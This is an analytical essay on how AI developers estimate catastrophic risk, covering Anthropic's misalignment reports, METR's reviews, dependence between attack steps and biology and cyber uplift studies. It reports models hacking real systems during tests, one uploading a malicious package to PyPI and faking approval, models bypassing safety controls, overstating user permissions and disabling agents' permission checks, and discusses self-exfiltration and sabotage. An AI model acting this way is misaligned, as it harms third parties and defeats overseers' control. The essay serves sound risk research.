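A single irreversible action gives monitors few chances to catch it. Anthropic treats such harms separately, and thinks the most likely are a model copying itself out of the company or running an unauthorized copy inside it. It expects to detect either one and limit the damage. thezvi finds this easier to believe for the unauthorized copy, since keeping it running takes a lot of conspicuous effort, but sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would turn out well. For use outside the company, Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", and relies more on catastrophic harm being less likely there.

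### METR's reviews

METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" conclusion in its 2025 review of the pilot and again in March 2026, though it found several of the supporting subclaims weak. For the March review, METR (2026) examined two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic gave it an unredacted text. It also used outside research, preliminary results from its own unreleased evaluations, and its measurement of how long a software task the model could complete. Because METR had evidence of its own, its agreement is stronger evidence than a second reading of Anthropic's argument would be.

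METR was also confident partly because people had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence against frequent, obvious misbehavior, which millions of conversations would probably have exposed, but much weaker evidence against misbehavior that is rare or hidden.

Such a record can miss a major incident. In August, Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real outside system during a test in January 2026, before both the February report and METR's review. METR's point about public use was still accurate, because the incident involved a preliminary version of the model in a test. But until the discovery, nobody at Anthropic or METR knew the break-in had happened.

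METR's October review of the August report is less of an independent check. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight". They could test Anthropic's reasoning but had no separate evidence from the company to check its factual claims.

### Would Anthropic notice?

thezvi accepts more of the August argument than the tone of the criticism suggests. Claims 1 and 3 are probably true for now, in thezvi's view, and a catastrophe in the near term is unlikely. But thezvi expected stronger arguments, and became slightly less confident that the risk was low after reading these. The main doubt is whether Anthropic would notice a serious problem. It had run tests in which models had unintended access to the internet, and didn't discover that some of them had hacked real organizations until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through about 141,000 transcripts.

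thezvi also rejects Claim 6, that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. For such misalignment to exist, training, testing and monitoring must all have missed it, so the same safeguards can't be expected to perform normally afterward. This seems right. The fraction left unmitigated should be an estimate for a world in which Anthropic's detection has already failed, and in the table above that would justify more than 0.4.

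Another objection, from thezvi, is that the total risk can't be "very low" if Claim 8 rates one part of it, engineered misalignment, as "low". Anthropic could answer that "low" in the title of a claim is ordinary English and not a rating. But the report doesn't strictly define either term, so that answer is hard to check.

The best reply to thezvi's main doubt is that Anthropic doesn't have to notice everything, because pervasive misalignment would by definition appear in many kinds of work, and Anthropic's staff use these models all day. After finding the January incident, Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the first pass. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else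 as serious.

This reply answers thezvi fairly well on hacking. It is less useful against the other pathways, because a search for internet access won't find poor effort on a safety project, and a search that uses Claude as the reader depends on Claude being trustworthy. It also does little to address context-dependent misalignment, where both sides would expect a long record of good behavior anyway.

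### Models that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, assessors got their first substantial evidence from real systems. A series of failures at OpenAI ended in the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. thezvi describes most of the damage as incidental, including accidental corruption of OpenAI's training process. Anthropic then searched its own records.

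Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and the January incident later. All four happened in cybersecurity tests that one outside partner had built. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given Claude access to the real internet. The safeguards against hacking were off, as is usual for such tests.

Anthropic was most concerned by Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't, and its actions were consistent with knowing that it wasn't. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the systems were real and let the model continue. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still carried out the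 attack.

That experiment weakens the most innocent explanation, that the model was mistaken about where it was. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards.

The UK AI Security Institute's case was different because its testers had deliberately given the models internet access. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. rud.is reports that the institute ran the task 122 times with several models between July 25 and 28, and that in ten runs a model acted against real targets. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

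Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the behaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21 percent) and in one of the other 79 (about 1 percent). The difference is too large to be luck, but neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the testers had removed the safeguards and given the models a hacking task in order to bring out hacking.

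In the most serious run, described earlier, the agent attacked a public software project and faked approval. It had also picked the wrong project. The deception was deliberate, though it was aimed at strangers and served the assigned task. The run shows that a model can combine several covert steps when a task seems to call for them, which matters for Claim 1 even if the model had no aims of its own.

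### Whether the incidents meet the precondition

In these incidents, models pursued a task recklessly, but none of the incidents revealed a hidden long-term goal. The September system card describes the same pattern in everyday work. In fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions, Mythos 5.1 got around a safety control or started other agents with their permission checks turned off in order to finish the user's task. It sometimes got around controls by overstating what the user had allowed. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception.

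So whether the precondition has happened depends on how an assessor words it:

| Wording of the precondition | Do the incidents meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| The model has a coherent, dangerous goal (the pilot and February reports) | No evidence of one |
| It performs a computation that a reasonable, fully informed person would find clearly objectionable (August) | Yes |
| Its misalignment is pervasive (August) | Not shown, since the serious cases all came from hacking tests |
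| Its misalignment could contribute to one of the eight pathways (August) | Arguably, since the same recklessness inside a developer could damage code or research |

An assessor who uses the August wording can no longer discount for the chance that a model is misaligned, because such misalignment has already occurred. It is still uncertain how much harm this kind of misalignment does and how much of that harm the safeguards prevent. Suppose an assessor had earlier put such recklessness in the third row of the table, with a 0.1 chance of existing. Its probability is now 1, so its product rises from 0.0004 to 0.004, and the total rises to 0.0052, or about 1 in 190. That is "low" on the earlier scale, even though the estimates of harm and mitigation have not changed.

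Anthropic's definition of known misalignment includes the size of the problem as well as its form, and attacking strangers' computers is a much bigger problem than cutting corners on a coding task. This weakens a reply Anthropic could make, that the first row covered both problems because it already knew about them. The harm estimate in that row should go up unless Anthropic had already allowed for attacks on real systems.

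The older wording is still useful for assessing the risk that a model patiently plans to escape, since that risk depends on coherent goals. The incidents provide little evidence of such goals. However, thezvi argues that a catastrophe doesn't require such a plan, since OpenAI's failures damaged its training process without one. An assessment that covers only hidden goals therefore needs a separate estimate for reckless models, just as it does for honest mistakes.

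### From "very low" to "low"

On July 24, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 (which has the same weights as Mythos 5) as very low. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" to reflect "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures".

Raising a rating while standing by the argument for the old one, as Anthropic did, makes sense if the assessor allows for the argument being wrong. Suppose the invented total of 0.0016 is right if Claim 1 holds, the total is 0.0124 if it doesn't, and there is a 10 percent chance that it doesn't. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.0016 + 0.1 × 0.0124, or about 1 in 370. The rating moves from "very low" to "low", and nearly half of the risk comes from the unlikely case in which the main argument fails.

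thezvi agrees that uncertainty about the argument alone justifies "low", and would lean toward "medium". Anthropic didn't publish a calculation like this one, so readers can't tell whether its increase was the right size. They also can't tell how much worse the incidents would have had to be for a larger one.

Anthropic made the change before it read the UK institute's transcripts. The August report therefore included Claim 2, that known misalignment does little expected harm, without the company's own analysis of one of the most serious cases. In September, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.1 because it judged that the new model added no significant risk. It published its assessment of the UK runs on October 23, so the September rating wasn't based on that assessment either.

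## Making later steps conditional on earlier ones

Several of Anthropic's claims about misalignment would fail together if its models were good at hiding what they do. Steps in a chain can similarly succeed together. Two steps are positively dependent if the success of one makes the other more likely, and negatively dependent if it makes the other less likely. The chain rule allows for both, but assessors often use a step's probability today, before the earlier steps have happened.

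### Who is left after a theft

A group that manages to steal a model's weights faces fewer safeguards than an ordinary customer. It is also probably more skilled, better funded and more determined than the average group that would like to steal them.

Suppose 100 groups want to build a weapon with a stolen model (the figures here are invented). Five are highly capable, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of stealing the weights and a 3 in 10 chance of then finishing a weapon. For each of the other 95, the chances are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. If every group had the weights, an average of about 2.5 percent would finish a weapon. But the five capable groups would commit about 98 percent of the thefts, so a group that has stolen the weights has about a 29 percent chance of finishing one. An assessor who multiplied the chance of theft by the 2.5 percent average would underestimate the chance of the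 whole chain by a factor of 12.

In this example, the two steps are dependent only because a more able group is more likely to succeed at both. Stealing the weights doesn't make any particular group better at building weapons. Assessors can account for this by estimating the chain separately for each kind of attacker and adding the results.

### How far dependence can move the answer

Suppose three steps each have a probability of 0.1 on their own. If they are independent, all three happen with probability 0.001. If they always happen together, the probability is 0.1, and if they never all coincide, it is 0. These limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For n steps with separate probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

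max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n steps) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The upper bound holds because a chain can't be more likely than its least likely step. For the lower bound, each step fails with probability 1 − p. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, and it equals the sum when no two steps fail together. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the lower bound.

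If each step has a probability of 0.1, assuming independence can make a three-step chain look up to 100 times less likely than it is, and a six-step chain up to 100,000 times. This error is part of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. Some published models of AI-assisted cyberattacks assume independence. Chains of likely steps are much less sensitive to this assumption. Four steps of 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.66 if they are independent, and between 0.6 and 0.9 whatever the dependence.

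The bounds are usually too wide to serve as an estimate. A range from 0 to 0.1 covers every rating on the scale used earlier, so an assessor could have excellent evidence for each step separately and still not know which rating is right.

### What reactor engineers learned

Nuclear engineers ran into this problem around 1970, when estimating how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail. *The Origins of the Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the dispute. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the US government's reactor safety advisers, estimated one failure in about a thousand attempts. General Electric, which built reactors, estimated the chance that a plant would need the system and the system would fail at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Plants typically needed the system every year, so the two estimates were of nearly the same thing, but they differed by a factor of hundreds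 of billions.

Epler had allowed for common causes, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect that also affected the backup parts. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. Whatever General Electric's method was, multiplying can easily produce such a figure. If five independent parts each fail once in 1,000 times, all five will fail together once in 1,000 trillion times. Experience can't correct such a number in time, either. Government staff wanted the chance of this kind of accident to be below 1 in 10 million, and confirming even that would have taken generations of operation.

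The government then commissioned a full study from Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The study, known as WASH-1400, came out in 1975 and used fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk of a major accident. In the official review, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found its treatment of common causes inadequate and judged that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results.

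However, Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The study had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which would make the true risk lower than estimated. The group thought the method was sound, although one member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could give high confidence in a very low probability of meltdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disavowed the executive summary, which NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) calls "a public humiliation". The study's reputation recovered after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island because it had identified key weaknesses behind that accident.

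The review's conclusion also applies to AI assessments. An assessor who finds a neglected dependence between steps has good reason to widen the range, but can't conclude that the total is too low without checking for mistakes that make it too high.

### Levels of dependence

WASH-1400 allowed for dependence between some human errors. In one example, a technician checks the calibration of three instruments and has a 1 in 100 chance of setting up the test equipment wrongly, which could make all three calibrations wrong. The analysts assumed that the technician would adjust the first instrument without suspicion, and would have a 9 in 10 chance of noticing the problem at the second. A technician who missed it there would also miss it at the third. The chance of getting all three wrong was therefore 0.01 × 1 × 0.1 × 1, or 1 in 1,000. If the three errors had been independent, each with a 1 in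 100 chance, it would have been 1 in a million.

Analysts can't always reason through a case in this detail, so Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, offered a shortcut. Their method, called THERP, has five levels of dependence. If N is the probability of an error on its own, each level gives its probability after an error in the task before. The same formulas can describe an attacker's successes:

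| Dependence | Formula | Result for N = 0.01 | Three steps of 0.1 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 1 in 476 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 1 in 191 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.5 | 1 in 33 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

Each formula moves the probability from N toward 1, by a twentieth of the distance for low dependence, a seventh for moderate and half for high. On the scale used earlier, even low dependence is enough to raise a three-step chain from "very low" to "low".

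The last column assumes, as Swain and Guttmann do, that each step depends only on the previous one. That probably understates the risk from a capable attacker, whose ability helps at every step.

To choose a level, they advise looking for tasks that are close together in time or place, serve the same function, or involve similar people, and taking the higher level when in doubt. They give the example of someone checking their own tax return. Adding up a column again in the same order is highly dependent on the first attempt, while adding it from the bottom up is much less so. Waiting a day makes the arithmetic essentially independent, but the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again. Anthropic faces a similar problem when it uses Claude to look for misbehavior by Claude. A second reading may catch a slip, but it won't reliably catch something that both models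 are inclined to overlook.

The formulas are based on little data. Swain and Guttmann called their values interim, and had rejected an earlier set because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades. They tried to measure dependence with students operating a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, they estimated that failing the first action moved the probability of failing the second between 20 and 100 percent of the way from its usual value to 1.

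That is well above THERP's 5 percent for low dependence, but each estimate rests on one or two double failures among 12 to 16 students. Yang and Park also assumed that each action would fail once in a thousand times on its own, but the students failed the earlier action in each pair between 6 and 33 percent of the time. Some of the apparent dependence may therefore be due to the students making many mistakes.

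An assessor should use the levels to test how much dependence would change the rating. Where there is enough information, the NRC's newer method is better. The analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next task, then estimates that task again under those circumstances. For a stolen model, this means asking an expert how likely a group is to succeed if it has the weights, no classifiers are running and nobody is watching. This is much easier to answer than whether theft and weapon-making are "moderately dependent".

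### The beta factor

For safeguards that might fail together, engineers often use the beta factor, which dates from the reactor work of the 1970s. Beta is the share of a safeguard's failures that come from a cause it has in common with the others. If two safeguards each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If p is 0.01 and the safeguards are independent, both fail with probability 0.0001. If beta is 0.1, the probability is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is about 11 times as high.

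The formula also shows that adding another safeguard of the same kind may help very little. With three independent safeguards, the chance that all fail would be 1 in a million. But if a shared cause can disable all three and beta is still 0.1, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, almost the same as with two. Removing the shared cause would help much more than adding a fourth safeguard.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) ask in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* whether this kind of analysis could help test the protections around AI models. The example of Anthropic's contractor platforms suggests it could. One setting there switched off both the classifiers and the logging, so beta was effectively 1 for that traffic. Nobody has the failure records needed to calculate a typical beta for AI safeguards, but a developer can list what its safeguards share, such as a configuration file, a base model, a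 set of training examples or an administrator's account.

A common cause can also connect whole categories of risk. McDermid and colleagues suggest treating automated AI research as such a cause, since a model that speeds up AI development could make dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and autonomous operation arrive closer together. An assessor who rates each category separately, assuming that progress in the others stays at today's pace, would underestimate the chance of several ratings rising at once.

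### Attackers choose

Reactor engineers developed these tools mostly for accidents, but an attacker might deliberately disable a valve when its backup is out of service.

Suppose the classifiers and the monitoring are each down on 1 percent of days. With a beta of 0.1, both are down together on about one day every two and a half years. An accident would have to fall on that day by chance, but an attacker who can tell when the safeguards are down can wait for it. For an attacker, the relevant probability is therefore the chance that such a day comes while they are waiting and that they notice it.

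Attackers can also choose between routes. If five routes each have a 1 in 10 chance of containing a serious flaw, an attacker who picks one at random finds a flaw 10 percent of the time. If the flaws are independent, an attacker who can inspect all five before choosing finds at least one 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Touzet and colleagues treat threat modeling as the branch of risk modeling that adds an adversary who intends harm, and such an adversary can raise the chance of success by choosing where to attack. How often a defense fails under random testing is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would fail against someone who has studied it.

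An attacker may create the common cause deliberately. They could work for months to steal one administrator's credentials if those credentials would let them turn off two safeguards at once. A beta estimated from ordinary outages would not reflect this, because nobody was trying to cause those outages. The formula can still show how much the rating depends on a shared weakness, as long as the assessor tries a wide range of values of beta, up to 1.

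### When a model copies itself out

Developers usually assess misalignment and theft in separate chapters, but misalignment can lead to theft. In its February report, Anthropic noted that if a model copied its weights to an outside server, it would create "new surfaces" from which people could steal them, possibly with weaker security than Anthropic's own systems. The risk of theft remains even if the model fails to keep itself running, because the copy may still be on the server.

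Suppose the chance of an ordinary theft of a model's weights in a year is 5 percent, and that if the model escapes by copying itself out, there is a 30 percent chance that someone takes the outside copy. Given an escape, the chance of theft by either route is 1 − 0.95 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, nearly seven times the ordinary figure. The overall chance of theft rises from 5 percent to only 5.3 percent if the chance of an escape is 1 percent, but to nearly 11 percent if it is 20 percent. The link between escape and theft can therefore be minor for today's rating and become important as models grow more capable.

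Anthropic considered the potential for harm from an escape relatively low because it thought Claude would struggle to cause a catastrophe once free. That reason doesn't apply to a person who finds the escaped copy and already has a plan for it. None of the seven published variants in the weapons assessment starts with a model escaping by copying itself. The simplest correction is to add self-copying to the fault tree as another way the weights could get out, so that every later step involving a stolen model accounts for it.

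Other forms of misalignment need their own estimates. Anthropic doesn't expect the most likely kinds of unauthorized copy inside the company to raise the risk of theft much. But a backdoor that a model plants in the company's code could make several other kinds of sabotage easier, and might also help a human intruder.

Misbehavior and opportunity can also depend on each other. In February, Anthropic accepted that Opus 4.6 might occasionally attempt sabotage in unusual contexts that disrupted its normal behavior, but thought these contexts were "somewhat unlikely" to overlap with the best opportunities for sabotage. That is reasonable if the contexts and opportunities are unrelated. But in the hacking incidents of 2026, the decision to test hacking created the temptation and was also the reason safeguards were missing. Those incidents weren't attempts to sabotage a developer, but an assessor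 should look for similar situations inside the company, such as safety tests that give a model unusual permissions.

### When earlier steps make later ones harder

Dependence can also lower a risk. THERP considers only positive dependence, so an assessor has to estimate negative dependence directly.

The attackers who are best at stealing weights may be among the least interested in carrying out a terrorist attack. A state, for example, will probably want a stolen model for its own research or espionage. A successful theft therefore suggests that the attacker is more skilled but also has a different motive, which may make the next step less likely overall. This is another reason to estimate the chain separately for states, criminals and insiders.

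An attempt can also alert the defenders. Anthropic thought it more likely than not that its monitoring would detect a failed attempt by Opus 4.6 to copy itself out, leaving time to add protections. For targeted sabotage of safety research, it argued that catching even a low percentage of attempts would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the rest. It also suggested that catching a model in the act might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would add. These arguments are good when the harm takes many steps or attempts, but weaker for theft of the weights, which nobody can undo. Even then, a warning could help the authorities find the thief or get a published copy taken down.

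An assessor can easily give detection too much credit. Suppose a thief's chance of completing the next step is 0.2 if nobody has noticed the theft and 0.05 if the developer knows about it. Noticing an attempt often stops it, so the developer knows about a smaller share of successful thefts than of attempts. Out of 100 attempts that would otherwise succeed, staff might notice 60 and stop 54 of those. That leaves 46 successful thefts, and the developer knows about only six. The chance of completing the next step, given a successful theft, is therefore about 0.18. An assessor who used the 60 percent detection rate for attempts would instead get 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.11. That is too low because most of the benefit of detection is already included in the lower probability of theft, and the assessor would be counting it again in the next step.

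## What uplift studies and quantified models measure

In an uplift study, researchers give some people a model and others an alternative, usually the internet, set everyone the same task and compare the results. This estimates one step in a chain of risks, the chance that someone completes the task if all the earlier steps have happened. Researchers can't run an experiment to find out how often an earlier step such as the theft of a model's weights happens.

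In an uplift study, the researchers take several preconditions as given. Participants have working access to the model, often with its safeguards switched off. They have agreed to attempt the task and don't risk arrest for it. In a laboratory study, the equipment and materials are already there. The result therefore doesn't measure how many people want to cause mass casualties, how many of them could get the same access, whether they could obtain materials undetected, or what would happen after the task. An assessor has to estimate each of those separately.

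### The main biology trials

Developers mostly test planning, which takes less time than laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards, while others used only the internet. Biodefense experts graded the plans. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which Beam's developer gave novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct a known virus. One group used only Beam, and the comparison group used only a rival model, Kimi K3, rather than the internet.

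*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place in a real laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The novices worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together model making a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

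The table gives results as ratios, where 1 means the model made no difference. The ratios for Anthropic's trials and the number of people in Zhang's come from a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

| Trial | Outcome | Compared with | Ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Score for a written plan | Internet | 2.53 | None given |
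| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Score for a written plan | Internet | 1.70 | None given |
| Beam | Score for a written plan | Kimi K3 | None given; lower scores with Beam | Not statistically significant |
| Zhang, 57 novices | Accuracy on computer-based problems | Internet | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues, 153 novices | Completing all three core tasks (5.2% against 6.6%) | Internet | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
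| Hong and colleagues, later pooled analysis | Success at a typical laboratory task | Internet | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against comparing such estimates directly, because the studies range from written tests to laboratory work. The ratio column therefore doesn't support a general uplift estimate of around 2. The studies also use different units, and a plan that scores two and a half times as high isn't two and a half times as likely to work. If only plans scoring above 80 out of 100 would work, raising the average from 20 to 50 might still produce no workable plans. If a few people did far better than the rest, it might instead increase the number of workable plans twentyfold.

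Unlike the others, the Beam trial compares Beam with a model that people could use instead, so it is relevant to marginal risk. It could find no difference between the two models even if both helped novices a great deal. The trial was also small and covered only one pathogen.

### What the laboratory trial found

Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It found no significant uplift, but an assessor can't use that result to assume zero uplift at that step of a risk chain.

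Other results point to some benefit. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. Of these participants, 68.8 percent kept cells alive, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The pooled analysis gives an 85.5 percent probability that models help with a typical task. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the planned one.

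The users probably account for much of the gap between Zhang's fourfold uplift and these results. In Zhang's study, novices with models beat internet-only experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, but the models often did better alone than when novices used them. In the laboratory, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials for one task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Someone with more training might get much more out of the same model.

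Hong and colleagues supplied the materials, simplified some of the work and let participants attempt the tasks separately, which made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. But participants could work only during sessions over eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take longer. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials over- or underestimate real-world effects. They also go out of date quickly. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. At the end of 2026, it is good evidence about what novices can do unaided, but much weaker evidence about current models.

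### Why a single link can mislead

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker who has completed the earlier steps has a 50 percent chance of completing the next. The attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If a model raises the chance at every step to 70 percent, the attack succeeds about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), which is 5.4 times as often. A researcher who studied only one step would find a 1.4-fold uplift and could fairly call it modest.

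Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task is about that size, but their results don't show the uplift compounding across tasks. Three steps with a 1.42-fold uplift each would together give about a 2.9-fold uplift, while the estimate from their statistical model for completing all three core tasks is 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35).

Results for a single step can also make the danger look too large. Suppose the model raises the probability of success from 0.5 to 0.7 on four of the five steps, but the fifth, perhaps obtaining a tightly controlled material, stays at 0.001. The probability of completing the whole chain rises almost fourfold, from 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 4,200. But it can't exceed 1 in 1,000 while the fifth step stays at 0.001, however much the model helps with the other four. Any evidence that the model helps with the fifth step therefore matters much more than large gains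 on the others.

The ratio also depends on who uses the model. Raising a novice's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.004 is a fourfold uplift but adds only 0.3 percentage points, while raising a well-equipped team's chance from 0.5 to 0.6 is a 1.2-fold uplift that adds ten points. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes this point about states, whose gain may be smaller in relative terms but matter more. Nobody has run a comparable trial with such a team, and Righetti expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run.

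### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

To get from one link to a risk, someone has to estimate the other links as well. SaferAI, the organization behind most of the work by Touzet and colleagues, has tried this for hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each, the expected damage in a year is:

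number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(an attempt succeeds) × damage per success

The first two factors give the frequency of attacks. The third is itself a chain, because an attack succeeds only if every step in it does. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges and moving from machine to machine.

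The researchers first estimated each factor for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, using past incidents and expert review. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty on one of two hacking benchmarks. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates, discussed them and estimated again. Each expert gave 50 estimates per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five difficulty levels. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked its answers.

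Murray and colleagues combined the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which probabilities depend on which others. They repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges to get a range for the total damage.

The estimated risk was higher with the best models of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose the most for amateur phishing. The estimates were significantly higher still with a model that could solve every task on both benchmarks. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios. An assessor who looked only at whether AI makes each attack more likely to succeed would therefore miss the risk from additional attackers and more damaging attacks.

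In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to lower the risk, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the rare high values that pull up an average. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, the humans predicted much larger increases in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the difference between the human and simulated experts supports that advice.

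### How independent are the steps?

The SaferAI team's models assume that all their parameters are independent, which the team has described as a limiting assumption. It is less restrictive than it sounds for the steps of an attack, because the experts estimated each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. It matters more for the other factors. For example, if ransomware became much more profitable, more criminals would presumably take it up, and businesses would spend more on defense. But the models hold defenses constant and let the number of attackers change only with the benchmark score.

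Murray and colleagues reply that the benchmark score captures some of the dependence, because a more capable model raises several factors together. In an invented example, attackers' best model has an even chance of passing a hacking test, and each of three steps has a 0.8 chance of success if the model passes and 0.2 if it doesn't. Each step's average chance is 0.5, and multiplying the three averages gives 0.125. Calculating the chain separately for each test result gives 0.512 and 0.008, which average 0.26, about twice the first estimate.

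This is a good reply for AI capability. But an unusually skilled gang or a badly defended company also makes several steps easier at once, and a benchmark score doesn't measure either. Conditioning each step only on the previous one has the same weakness here as in THERP, unless the experts imagine an attacker who has already succeeded at every earlier step.

The team didn't model the remaining dependence because experts would have to estimate still more parameters, and poor estimates could do more harm than good. That is a fair practical argument, but an assessor can still rerun the calculation with the stronger levels of dependence described in the last section to see whether the rating changes.

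Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, since people can still jailbreak even the leading models. Developers using the figures for a protected model therefore need to include a factor for the chance that attackers get that access.

### From a trial result to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts with a result that a laboratory trial might produce and works forward to the harm. The scenario is one person, or a very small group, trying to start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies six factors:

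1. The number of people with a given education and enough money.
2. The share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
3. The share who could also manage the rest of the operation without being stopped.
4. The share who would try in a given year.
5. The chance that an attack grows into an epidemic.
6. The number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimates the factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with science degrees and everyone else. In the main AI scenario, a trial finds that models enable an additional 10 percent of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and a panel of judges rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Before any safeguards, the estimates change as follows, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

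| | Without the AI capability | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic in a year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths in a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the estimates and gave their own. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their agreement comes partly from seeing its numbers.

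The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people don't have biology doctorates, and Righetti thinks they are much less likely to attempt an attack than those who do. The sevenfold figure depends on Righetti's assumption that people without doctorates become twice as likely to try once AI makes success more likely. With intent held constant, the central values give about a fourfold increase in risk.

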